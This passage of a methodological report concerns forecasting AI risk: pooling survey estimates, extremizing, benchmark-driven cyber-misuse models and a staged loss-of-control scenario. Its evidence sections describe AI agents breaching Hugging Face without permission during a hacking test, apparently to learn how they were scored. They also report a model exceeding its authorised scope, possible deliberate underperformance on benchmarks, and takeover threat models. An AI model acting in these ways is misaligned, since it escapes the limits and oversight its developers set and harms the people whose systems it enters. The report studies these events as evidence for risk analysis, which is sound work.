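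The survey also asked for six conditional probabilities, adapted from Carlsmith's premises. The average answers ranged from 57 per cent, for AI permanently disempowering nearly everyone once it had the power to do great damage, to 97 per cent, for strong incentives to build such systems. Their product is 18.7 per cent. The essay argues that this figure hides the respondents' uncertainty about each stage. It therefore uses a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the question of why we see no signs of alien civilisations:

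1. For each stage, choose one respondent's answer at random.
2. Multiply the six answers, which may come from six different people.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and look at the whole range of results.

Most of the results are low, because a high answer can't make up for a very low one. Six answers of 60 per cent give a product of 4.7 per cent. If one of them is 10 per cent instead, the product falls to 0.8 per cent. Raising another to 100 per cent then increases the product only to 1.3 per cent. In about half of the simulations, the risk was below 3 per cent. The essay concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world.

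Readers objected to two parts of the calculation. The first was how it averages the 5,000 results. To get 1.6 per cent, it converts the probabilities to odds, takes their geometric mean (the 5,000th root of their product) and converts that back to a probability. This can be a sensible way to pool several people's opinions, but it isn't the right way to average over possible worlds. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a risk is 1 or 49 per cent. The overall risk is 25 per cent, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9 per cent.

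The essay's own results give a 7.6 per cent chance that the risk is above 35 per cent, and those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7 per cent, to the overall risk. If the results represent worlds we might live in, the overall risk can't be as low as 1.6 per cent. The ordinary average of the results is 9.65 per cent.

The second objection is that each respondent's answers are correlated across stages, as those of Carlsmith's reviewers were. Choosing each stage's answer from a different person removes this correlation. In one reader's example, one person gives all six stages 10 per cent and another gives them all 99 per cent. Their path probabilities average 47 per cent, but mixing their answers at random gives an average of 2.6 per cent.

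The essay's author acknowledged that the method is very sensitive to correlated answers, and checked the effect by multiplying each respondent's own six answers.

| How the answers were combined | Geometric mean of the odds | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed at random between respondents | 1.6% | 9.65% |
| Each respondent's own answers multiplied | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The top right figure is close to what averaging by stage would give, and the figure below it is an average by path. Mixing the answers therefore lowers the ordinary average by a little less than half. The choice of average matters more, changing the result by a factor of more than seven in the bottom row, so most of the fall from 17.3 to 1.6 per cent comes from using the geometric mean. The comparison is approximate because some survey answers are missing.

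The essay's point about uncertainty is still useful for planning. Suppose a house probably has good wiring, which carries a 1 per cent risk of fire each year, but may have bad wiring, which carries a 50 per cent risk, and the overall risk is 10 per cent. The owner should find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to replace it, and should insure against a 10 per cent risk until then. Similarly, the wide range of the simulated results is a reason to investigate the stages that respondents disagree about most, but it doesn't reduce the overall risk.

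We can't tell from the survey how many independent views it contains either. Its 42 respondents came from online communities that discuss AI risk with one another. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth 1.95 independent forecasters, only slightly more than the 1.82 from a panel of ten with the same correlation.

### When to push an average towards the extremes

The average of several forecasts is sometimes too close to 50 per cent. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50 per cent, and each then finds a different piece of evidence that triples the odds. Both arrive at 75 per cent, so their average is also 75 per cent. But someone with both pieces of evidence would arrive at odds of 9:1, or 90 per cent. Moving the average further from 50 per cent, which forecasters call extremizing, corrects for each forecaster lacking the other's evidence.

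If both forecasters relied on the same piece of evidence, 75 per cent is already correct and extremizing would count the evidence twice. Most panels share some of their evidence but not all of it. Suppose two forecasters start at even odds, both read a report that triples the odds, and each also has private evidence that doubles them. Each reaches odds of 6:1, or 86 per cent. The correct combined odds are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12:1, or 92 per cent. Multiplying their odds as if they were independent would give 36:1, or 97 per cent.

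When the private evidence is independent given the truth of the hypothesis, the general rule for *n* forecasters is

combined odds = product of the forecasters' odds / (shared odds)ⁿ⁻¹

The shared odds are the odds someone would give if they had the forecasters' common starting point and saw only the evidence all of them share. In the last example they are 3:1, so the combined odds are 6 × 6 / 3 = 12, or 12:1. The rule moves the forecast away from this shared view, which may be far from 50 per cent.

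This distinction is especially important for rare catastrophes. Suppose two forecasters share an initial estimate of 1 per cent, and each finds independent evidence that raises it to 4 per cent. Their combined estimate should be about 15 per cent. Extremizing often means raising the odds of the average forecast to a power greater than 1. Squaring the odds here would reduce 4 per cent to less than 0.2 per cent, even though both forecasters found evidence that the risk was higher than they first thought.

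In a scenario tree, extremizing each stage can have the opposite effect from extremizing the path probability. Suppose a panel's average is 0.6 at each of five stages, so the path probability is 7.8 per cent. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5 at every stage changes each 0.6 to about 0.65 and increases the path probability to 11 per cent. Applying the same power to the path probability reduces it to 2.4 per cent. Which result is better depends on what evidence the forecasters already shared about each stage and about the outcome as a whole.

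A panel's record can help determine how much to extremize its average. If its averages on similar questions have consistently been too close to the shared starting point, it is reasonable to apply a correction that would have improved those forecasts. Without such a record, extremizing requires some reason to think that the members hold different evidence. Forecasters who have spent weeks discussing the same reports have probably shared most of their private evidence, so their average needs little or no extremizing, however many of them agree.

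## One benchmark result used at several steps of a risk model

Several numbers in one risk model can depend on the same measurement. Researchers estimating how much harm AI could cause have few records of actual harm, so they often rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems. The same benchmark score may then affect the estimates of how many people misuse AI, how often they try and how often they succeed. The forecaster has to decide whether these are separate effects or the same effect counted more than once.

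### From a scenario to an annual loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a staged method, which Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply to cyberattacks. The method has six steps:

1. The researchers choose scenarios, each combining a kind of attacker, a kind of target and a kind of attack. Their example categories allow 560 combinations. For the cyber study they kept nine scenarios, dropping unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates and favouring attacks that have been common in the past.
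2. They divide each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The probability of success is itself a product over several steps.
3. They estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. This baseline comes from incident reports and published statistics, and an expert in the field reviews it.
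4. They choose an indicator for each factor, which in practice is a benchmark. It has to be relevant to the factor, respected by other researchers, and hard enough that current systems don't already score near the maximum.
5. They ask experts what value each factor would take if attackers had an AI system that could reliably solve a particular benchmark task but usually failed at anything harder.
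6. They turn each answer into a probability distribution, then draw values at random many times and combine them. This is a Monte Carlo simulation, and it gives a range of possible losses instead of a single figure.

The four factors combine by multiplication:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

One scenario is ransomware against small firms, in which criminals lock a firm's data and demand payment. The baseline assumption is that 10 groups each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. The expected loss is therefore roughly $102 million a year.

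The method includes some protection against double counting. When the researchers divide a scenario into steps, they leave out any step that would fail only for reasons an earlier step already covers. The estimate that 30 per cent of ransomware victims pay could have been used either as the last step of a successful attack or to reduce the average payment. The researchers used it to reduce the average payment, from $550,000 to $165,000, and left it out of the 6.4 per cent. Using it in both places would have reduced the expected payment to less than $50,000 and understated the risk.

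To test whether an expert reviewer would notice bad baseline figures, Murray and colleagues altered three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, along with the reasons for them. They told the reviewer that the scenario might contain false values. He objected to all three, though sometimes mildly. He suggested 60 per cent for a probability they had raised from 50 to 85 per cent, but said only that another, raised from 70 to 90 per cent, felt "a little high". This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, who knew to look for errors.

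### The expert panel and the language models

A Delphi panel is a group of experts who estimate the same quantities separately, compare their answers and reasons, and then estimate again. The experts can learn from one another without having to agree. For the cyber study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. For each factor and each level of AI capability, the experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters and gave their final estimates privately.

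This took so much work that the panel covered only ransomware against small firms. That scenario has ten factors that could change with AI, and the researchers asked about five levels of capability for each, so every expert had to make 50 sets of estimates in each round.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. They compared its estimates with the human panel's on the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were within 6 per cent of the panel's on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. As a result, the panel's estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's.

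The five simulated experts also disagreed less than the human experts did. Their agreement is weak evidence that they were right, because all five came from the same language model. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, they would be worth about 1.2 independent estimators by Clemen and Winkler's formula.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk with the AI systems of October 2025 was higher than the baseline. It was higher still for a system that could reliably solve every task in the benchmarks. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

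In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large firms, the risk with 2025 systems fell below the baseline. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts thought that AI tools would sometimes hinder the attackers. Their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the average. A loss that is usually $1 million but has a 10 per cent chance of being $20 million averages $2.9 million. An estimator who forgets the rare large loss will put the average at $1 million, about two-thirds lower, even if AI has changed nothing.

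The ranges are very wide. Using the language model's estimates and 2025 systems, the simulation put the 5th percentile of annual loss from ransomware against small firms at $9 million and the 95th at $1.7 billion. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Among other limitations, they assume attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, and they leave out any improvement in defences.

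### When one score may raise several factors

Two benchmarks supply the evidence for all ten factors in the ransomware scenario. BountyBench, which uses real software flaws, informs the number of attackers, the number of attempts and three early steps of the attack. Cybench, a set of competition puzzles, informs three other steps and the two kinds of damage (the ransom and the cost of recovery). Some of these links are weak; Murray and colleagues say ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark.

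A risk model can use one score at several steps without double counting. A more capable AI system may help at two steps of an attack, and the score is still relevant to the second step when the first is assumed to have succeeded. The developer's report in the earlier example was different because it gave no further information about misbehaviour once automated research was assumed.

The score can also affect estimates of both the number of attackers and their success rate. If an attack becomes easier, more people may try it, and a larger share of attempts may succeed. These effects are separate, so the model should multiply them. Double counting occurs when the estimates for two factors both include the same gain.

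Suppose that ten groups each make 20 attempts a year and succeed 5 per cent of the time. A new AI system then halves the time an attempt takes. The groups can use the saved time to make twice as many attempts or to prepare each attempt well enough to double its chance of success, but they can't use the same hours for both. Suppose also that the system attracts ten new, less skilled groups, which succeed only 2 per cent of the time.

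| Assumption | Groups | Attempts per group | Success rate | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 20 | 5% | 10 |
| Saved time goes into more attempts | 10 | 40 | 5% | 20 |
| Saved time raises attempts and success rate | 10 | 40 | 10% | 40 |
| The same, with newcomers as successful as the others | 20 | 40 | 10% | 80 |
| Saved time counted once, with less successful newcomers | 20 | 40 | 3.5% on average | 28 |

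The correct figure is 28, but a forecaster who doubles all three factors gets 80. Each doubling seems reasonable on its own. To find the mistake, the forecaster can hold the number of attempts at its new value of 40 and ask whether the AI system would still raise the success rate. It would if the system also improves the quality of the work, but not if it only saves time that the groups have already spent on the extra attempts.

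This mistake is easy to make in the cyber study. Murray and colleagues link BountyBench to the numbers of attackers and attempts because its tasks resemble the early steps of an attack, so the experts have to judge three kinds of factor from the same similarity. Some experts did separate the effects, arguing in the workshop that the main barrier to new ransomware groups isn't technical, so better technical help might not bring in many newcomers. Others thought that existing groups might avoid making many more attempts for fear of attracting attention.

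The published breakdown of the results can't reveal double counting because it credits each factor in proportion to the logarithm of its increase. If a forecaster wrongly counts one doubling under both attempts and success rate, each factor gets half the credit, and the single doubling looks like two equally important effects.

The model also leaves out a connection between these factors. Murray and colleagues note in the methodology paper that a higher chance of success should attract more attackers, but they don't measure how the two vary together. This omission could make the estimate too low, although assuming that newcomers are as skilled as established groups could make it too high.

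Experts face a related difficulty when they judge the steps of an attack separately. Murray and colleagues ask them for the probability of each step given only the step before it, and argue that this is enough because an attack fails if any step fails. But it is enough only if success at one step implies success at all the earlier ones, or if the earlier steps don't change the probability of the next step once the outcome of the latest one is known.

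In the earlier alignment example, three failures shared a common factor and had a joint probability of 0.378, but conditioning each failure only on the one before it gives 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.34. In a cyberattack, the common factor could be the attacker's skill or the weakness of the target's defences. Experts who take the question to mean "given that the attack has got this far" will avoid the error, so the question should state that condition.

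Even without double counting, using one indicator for several factors compounds mistakes. If experts overrate the practical importance of BountyBench and set all five factors that rely on it 20 per cent too high, the errors multiply and the expected loss is about 2.5 times too high. These errors share a cause, so they don't tend to offset one another as five unrelated errors would.

### Simulating the uncertainty

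A shared cause also affects the spread of the simulated results. Suppose there is a 50% chance that skill at BountyBench carries over to real attacks. If it does, all five factors that depend on it double; otherwise, they all stay the same.

| How the simulation draws the five factors | Chance that the loss stays the same | Chance that it rises 32-fold | Average loss, as a multiple of the original |
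|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 3% | 3% | 7.6 |
| Together | 50% | 50% | 16.5 |

Drawing the factors separately lets high values for some offset low values for others. Most of the simulated losses are then four or eight times the original loss, although neither result is possible in this example. The average simulated loss is less than half what it should be.

Murray and colleagues avoid part of this problem by drawing all the factors in each run from one expert's answers. If one expert expects no change in any factor and another expects all five to double, the simulation gives the second row of the table, the same result as averaging whole paths. Mixing the experts' answers within a run, as "Dissolving AI Risk" did with its survey, would give the first row.

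But an expert may also be unsure whether benchmark skill carries over, and separate ranges for each factor don't show how the factors should vary together. The benchmark result doesn't link them either, because the simulation keeps its level fixed while varying what that level implies. Statisticians can link the draws with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions without changing any of them. Murray and colleagues mention this option but don't use it, to keep the cyber model simple. The range from $9 million to $1.7 billion may therefore still be too narrow.

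Murray and colleagues also point out that the score itself may be wrong. Testers may fail to get the best performance from an AI system, or the system may deliberately do badly. Either would make every estimate that depends on the score too low. They expect that this possibility would matter more than any other parameter if a risk model included it.

### Good evidence that doesn't join up

So far the question has been whether one result counts too often. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, raises a different problem: several well-supported results may fail to form a chain at all. He writes the principle as

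Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Even if the evidence for each of two inferences is good enough for that inference's intended use, it may not be good enough for an argument that makes the first inference and then the second.

Suppose that an AI system makes errors on 10 per cent of benchmark questions about law, and that in another study lawyers catch 80 per cent of the errors in AI-written drafts. If both rates held for a law firm's cases, 2 per cent of the system's work there would contain an uncaught error (0.10 × 0.20). But the firm's cases may be harder than the benchmark, and the errors in them less obvious than those in the second study. If the system errs on 20 per cent of the firm's cases and the lawyers catch only half of those errors, 10 per cent of the work will contain an uncaught error, even if both studies were correct about what they measured.

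Reynolds gives a real example of a faulty inference. Companies advertised their legal research tools as free of invented information, citing how they had built them, but a later evaluation found invented information in the answers to more than 17 per cent of queries.

He checks whether two inferences connect by comparing the conclusion of the first with the starting point of the second on five points: object, population, conditions, outcome and period. In the cyber study, the benchmark and the risk factors differ on all five.

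| | What the benchmark measures | What the risk model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Object | An AI system | A criminal group using an AI system |
| Population | Tasks chosen for a test | Organisations that criminals attack |
| Conditions | A test environment | Networks that people may be defending |
| Outcome | Whether the system solves the task | How often attackers try and succeed, and at what cost |
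| Period | When the test took place | The following year |

The expert panel exists to account for these differences, so they don't make the model wrong. Reynolds allows for this kind of adjustment but requires separate evidence that it is sound. Nobody has yet checked the experts' estimates against the effects of real AI systems on real attacks. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions ahead of experiments that compare people's performance with and without AI.

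Even when two inferences concern the same thing, a summary can discard information the second needs. The best BountyBench result available to Murray and colleagues came from a system that solved five tasks, with three tries at each. In their ranking of 47 tasks by difficulty, these were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the first 14 tasks.

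The estimates the researchers used therefore described a system that could solve all 14 of those tasks and nothing harder. The real system had solved only two of them, along with three much harder ones. The researchers acknowledge this mismatch, which affects all five factors that depend on the benchmark.

Reynolds adds that results may depend on one another because they share data or come from related AI systems. In the cyber study, language models helped rank the BountyBench tasks by difficulty and also estimated what solving them would mean for attackers. An error in interpreting a task could therefore affect both its rank and its estimated effect. The researchers had human experts check parts of the ranking and of the estimates.

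His principle puts the burden of proof on whoever combines the results. For a scenario tree, this means checking that a published P(B|A) refers to the same A as the published P(A). The principle doesn't show that any particular chain fails, and he says that existing theories of test validity can already accommodate it.

### What the workshop left open

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts and find no consensus on the best way to model AI risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to use "state of the art" methods, but doesn't say what these are. The unsolved questions in the report include:

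- what data to use, and how to structure a risk model;
- how to use several models together, how much of the range of risks they should cover, and how finely to divide each one;
- how to obtain estimates from experts;
- how to validate a model and keep track of its assumptions;
- who should build, check and oversee the models.

A Bayesian network could represent the dependence that a shared indicator creates, but Jackson and colleagues warn that experts struggle to give well-calibrated estimates for such networks. Adding every plausible connection to the cyber model would require many more estimates from a panel that already had to give 50 sets per round.

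The methodology paper describes the same trade-off for benchmarks. Several benchmarks could measure a complex skill better than one, but experts would then have to consider every combination of scores. With two benchmarks of five levels each, a single factor would need 25 sets of estimates instead of five. To reduce this work, Murray and colleagues suggest combining the scores into one underlying measure of capability, but any errors in that measure would still affect every factor that used it.

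## Judging how well each stage is supported

One stage of a tree may rest on years of measurements and another on intuition, yet both can have a probability of 0.4. A forecaster can show the difference by keeping a short written record of the evidence for each stage, which also reveals any evidence used at two stages. The format below is original to this report, and nobody has tested whether it improves forecasts.

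### What the record contains

Each item of evidence gets one line with five entries:

- the evidence, stated as an event or a measurement and not as someone's conclusion from it;
- its origin, including whose data it uses and which other items share that source;
- the stage it bears on once the forecaster assumes the earlier stages;
- its direction and strength;
- what is missing, meaning the observation that would do most to change the estimate.

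Evidence for a stage is weak if its likelihood ratio is at most 1.5, moderate if it is between 1.5 and 3, and strong if it is higher. For evidence against a stage, the same scale applies to the reciprocal of the ratio, so a ratio of 0.5 is moderate. Moderate evidence with a ratio of 2 raises a probability from 0.40 to 0.57.

Other people's forecasts don't belong in the record as evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes several researchers who expect disaster soon, and calls a November report by the testing organisation METR the most influential new evidence behind such warnings. A forecaster who entered the report and then each prediction based on it would count the report several times.

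The example here is a tree with five stages:

1. AI systems do most of the research at a leading AI developer.
2. Their work makes AI progress at least twice as fast as it would otherwise be, and this lasts.
3. The resulting systems act against their instructions in ways that could do serious harm.
4. Technical and human safeguards fail to stop them.
5. Humans lose control at a large scale.

### Automated research and the pace of progress

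The most direct evidence for stage 1 comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

METR's time horizon is less direct evidence. It is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) consider it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. They estimated that it was doubling every four to four and a half months. But METR said in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

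The blogger Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such charts with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. He finds that from June to October, the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. He argues that test tasks need answers a computer can mark, and that real work is messier. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail. The evidence for rapid automation therefore comes mainly from Anthropic and the evidence against it mainly from OpenAI, and each could be accurate for the company it describes.

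Forecasters can also agree about test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone who expects benchmark scores to rise quickly may still expect human-level AI to arrive late, because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it. For that person, a high score has a likelihood ratio close to 1 at stage 1.

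The November report bears on stage 2. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there was about twice as fast as in the past. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, METR would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly 2 to the power of 0.8. Applying the same calculation to the ends of METR's range gives 1.2 and 2.4.

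In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document that reports a model's safety tests) found no sustained doubling of the pace attributable to AI. This is consistent with METR's finding, because METR's doubling includes causes other than AI, and 1.7 is still short of 2. The two findings aren't independent, because both depend on Anthropic's internal data. METR brought outside judgement, but Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it depends on the company's cooperation.

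METR's estimate also describes a company where people still lead most of the research, while stage 2 assumes that AI does most of it. A simple model helps connect the two. If AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, progress becomes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. A share of 26 per cent gives 1.35, and 80 per cent gives 5. METR's figure of 1.7 is higher than 1.35, perhaps because AI also speeds up work that people lead. However, if half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, the speed-up can't exceed 2 unless AI also reduces the need for experiments. The record should list the share of time spent waiting for experiments as missing.

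Many people changed their forecasts after METR's report. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks they should have made much of that change months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI described their own pace. Suppose the companies' statements have a likelihood ratio of 2, and METR's report has a ratio of 2.5 by itself but only 1.4 for someone who already knew the statements. The combined ratio is then 2 × 1.4 = 2.8, not 2 × 2.5 = 5. A forecaster who ignored the statements at first may now make the whole change at once, but should still use a combined ratio of 2.8.

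### One incident and its many reports

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Hugging Face disclosed the attack that month, and OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on it in August. Journalists and lecturers have since described the attack many times.

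All these accounts concern one event. Suppose the event has a probability of 0.6 if stage 3 will come true and 0.2 if it won't, and that each source reports it with a probability of 0.9 if it happened and 0.1 if it didn't. One report then has a likelihood ratio of 2.2 for stage 3, two independent reports have a combined ratio of 2.9, and three have 3.0. More reports can only remove doubt that the event occurred, so the ratio never exceeds 3. Multiplying by 2.2 for each of three reports would wrongly give 11.

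The record should therefore give the incident one line and list the reports under its origin. A later report may still contribute a new fact. For example, METR judged that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the test scored them. That finding justifies a further adjustment, but only for what it adds about the agents' conduct once the attack is already known.

The 700 agents came from one company, took part in one test and exchanged messages, so their behaviour amounts to far fewer than 700 independent observations. According to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems during the year. For stage 3, the number of developers involved is more informative than the number of systems breached, because one fault in one model can lead to many breaches.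 Even the four developers are not fully independent evidence if they train their models in similar ways.

### Ability and conduct

The July incident was evidence that AI agents could get past barriers and would do so without permission. Their conduct bears mainly on stage 3, and their ability mainly on stage 4. A forecaster can separate the two by using the earlier rule for overlapping evidence and judging the conduct given the ability. The table gives illustrative ratios for each stage.

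| Part of the incident | Stage 3 | Stage 4, assuming stage 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can get past barriers | 1 | 2 |
| Agents do so without permission | 3 | 1 |
| Whole incident | 3 | 2 |

If stage 3 starts at 0.5 and stage 4 at 0.3, their joint probability rises from 0.15 to 0.35. A forecaster who treated the incident as a single alarming fact and used a ratio of 6 at both stages would get 0.62.

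The right ratios also depend on what the forecaster already knew. Someone who had seen earlier tests of the agents' hacking skill should give the new evidence of that skill a ratio close to 1. The agents' conduct is weaker evidence than it would have been in ordinary office work, because they were in a test where their assigned task was to hack something, though not Hugging Face.

A single episode can also make one stage more likely and another less likely. In September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. The test results make stage 3 more likely. OpenAI's response makes stage 4 less likely, because the tests caught the problem and the company held the model back. We can use both facts without double counting, because the response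 is still evidence about stage 4 after we assume the bad conduct.

Zvi notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, in November, so the shelving didn't lead to a long halt in releases. To judge how reassuring the shelving was, a forecaster would need to know what changed between the versions and whether the newer ones passed the same tests.

Evidence about safeguards can also concern the wrong kind of threat. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, told the Harvard Gazette that developers who control all access to a model can make it very secure against consistent forms of misuse. His remark is only weak evidence that safeguards will hold at stage 4, where the threat comes from the AI system itself rather than a user, and the system might interfere with the safeguards.

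There is almost no direct evidence for stage 5. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that the July incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. He says the main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. The resemblance is relevant to stages 3 and 4, but it adds little about stage 5 once a forecaster assumes those stages.

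The missing aims are slight evidence against stage 5. If systems capable of causing stage 5 would reveal such aims in 20 per cent of incidents like this one, and other systems never would, the likelihood ratio for their absence is 0.8.

Christiano also estimates a roughly 50% chance of an AI takeover if people build AI as quickly and easily as they can. This estimate covers a whole course of events, so using it as the probability of stage 5 would count the doubts about earlier stages twice.

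### The record filled in

The ratings below are illustrative judgements of the evidence up to late November 2026.

| Stage | Evidence | Origin | Effect on the stage | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI leads 26% of research work | Anthropic, rated by its own models | Raises it moderately | Ratings by outsiders |
| 1 | AI completes longer test tasks | METR | Raises it weakly | Reliable tests above 16 hours |
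| 1 | Real research tasks lengthen slowly | OpenAI data, analysed by Naam | Lowers it moderately | The same data from Anthropic |
| 2 | AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast | METR, using Anthropic's data | Raises it moderately | The redacted evidence; the size of bottlenecks |
| 2 | No sustained doubling due to AI | Anthropic | Lowers it weakly | A measurement after most research is automated |
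| 3 | Conduct in the July incident | Hugging Face, OpenAI, METR, Redwood | Raises it moderately | Conduct outside hacking tests |
| 3 | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its scope | Press report on OpenAI's tests | Raises it weakly | The test results |
| 4 | Ability in the July incident | As for conduct | Raises it moderately | Tests of the improved safeguards |
| 4 | OpenAI holds back a model | Press report | Lowers it weakly | What changed before the next release |
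| 5 | No sign of an aim to take over | Christiano | Lowers it weakly | Any comparable event, or a tested theory |

The origin column shows that the main evidence for both stage 1 and stage 2 depends on Anthropic's data. If the company overstates how much its models contribute to research, both stages will look too likely. The evidence for stages 3 and 4 has a different weakness, because it comes from systems and safeguards that people developed with some help from AI, while those stages concern systems developed after AI has taken over most of the research.

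### When a stage comes true

A stage that comes true gets a probability of 1. In the original two-stage example, P(B|A) was 0.3. If A happens, the path probability rises from 0.12 to 0.3, but P(B|A) doesn't change, because the forecaster already assumed A when estimating it. If the forecaster feels that the news of A alone justifies a higher P(B|A), the earlier estimate was too low, as in the multiple-stage fallacy.

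However, the way a stage comes true can change the probability of the next one. Suppose that if AI takes over most research (A), there is a 60 per cent chance that developers proceed cautiously and a 40 per cent chance that they rush. If misbehaviour at scale (B) has a probability of 0.1 under caution and 0.6 in a rush, the weighted average gives P(B|A) = 0.3. If A happens and the developers are clearly rushing, the forecaster should raise P(B|A) to 0.6 solely because of how A happened.

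After a stage comes true, the forecaster can delete the evidence that bore only on that stage. For example, once AI systems clearly do most AI research, the forecaster can delete Anthropic's 26 per cent figure. METR's estimate stays in the record, because people may still disagree about how much faster progress has become.

The forecaster also has to decide in advance what counts as a stage coming true. If stage 3 required only that AI systems act against their instructions, it would already have happened in 2026. Here it requires conduct that could do serious harm, and people could disagree about whether the July attack qualifies.

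Changing a stage's definition afterwards also changes the probabilities of the later stages. Suppose the strict version of stage 3 has a probability of 0.5 and the stages after it have a joint probability of 0.2, for a total of 0.10. A forecaster who switches to the loose version can set stage 3 to 1. But if catastrophe still requires the more serious conduct, the joint probability of the later stages must fall to 0.10. Keeping it at 0.2 would double the total without any new information.

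### Testing a scenario against the data that built it

The record also helps when someone claims that events have confirmed a scenario. *AI 2027* is a useful test case because its team published dated predictions and later graded them. *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview with one of the team, describes a trade-off in which vague statements are more likely to be true, but detailed ones provide specific hypotheses to examine, even when a particular hypothesis is unlikely.

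AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. An update in July 2026 raised the figure to about 75 per cent. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, about 33 months before the end of 2027. The progress it describes for that period would take about 51 months at 65 per cent of the pace, ending in mid-2029, or 44 months at 75 per cent, ending in late 2028.

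Lifland and colleagues used a different measure in November and got a different answer. They calculated that a speed-up of 1.7 from AI put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. They then all forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. The five-month figure is based on METR's estimate, so a forecaster who has already entered that estimate at stage 2 can't also count this comparison as further evidence that progress is speeding up.

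Grades also depend on the starting point. The AI Futures Project has acknowledged that *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025, because METR had not yet published a study that found AI tools slowing them down. Suppose the scenario had put the benefit at 10 per cent at the start of the year and 20 per cent at the end, while the true figures were zero and 10. The benefit would have risen by 10 percentage points, as predicted, but a grader who compared the true figure at the end with the scenario's figure at the start would find no progress.

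The early predictions provide little evidence about the later parts of the scenario. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* objects that nobody can yet grade a claim about a model's alignment the way they can grade a benchmark score. Fast progress on benchmarks would be about equally likely whether or not AI systems remain under control, so its likelihood ratio should be close to 1 at the later stages.

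Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a fact supports a theory more when the theory predicted it than when the theory was fitted to it afterwards (accommodation). William Whewell thought in 1840 that prediction was especially valuable. John Stuart Mill replied in 1843 that no serious scientist could see more than a psychological difference between the two.

Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, use a murder case based on a real one to show how both could be right. Police arrest a man running from the scene with the victim's blood on his clothes. He claims he only saw the murder and that the killer was a huge Samoan man. Pacific Islanders make up about 1 per cent of the city's population. Analysts then test DNA from the scene and find an unknown person's profile that is much more common among Samoans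 than in most other groups.

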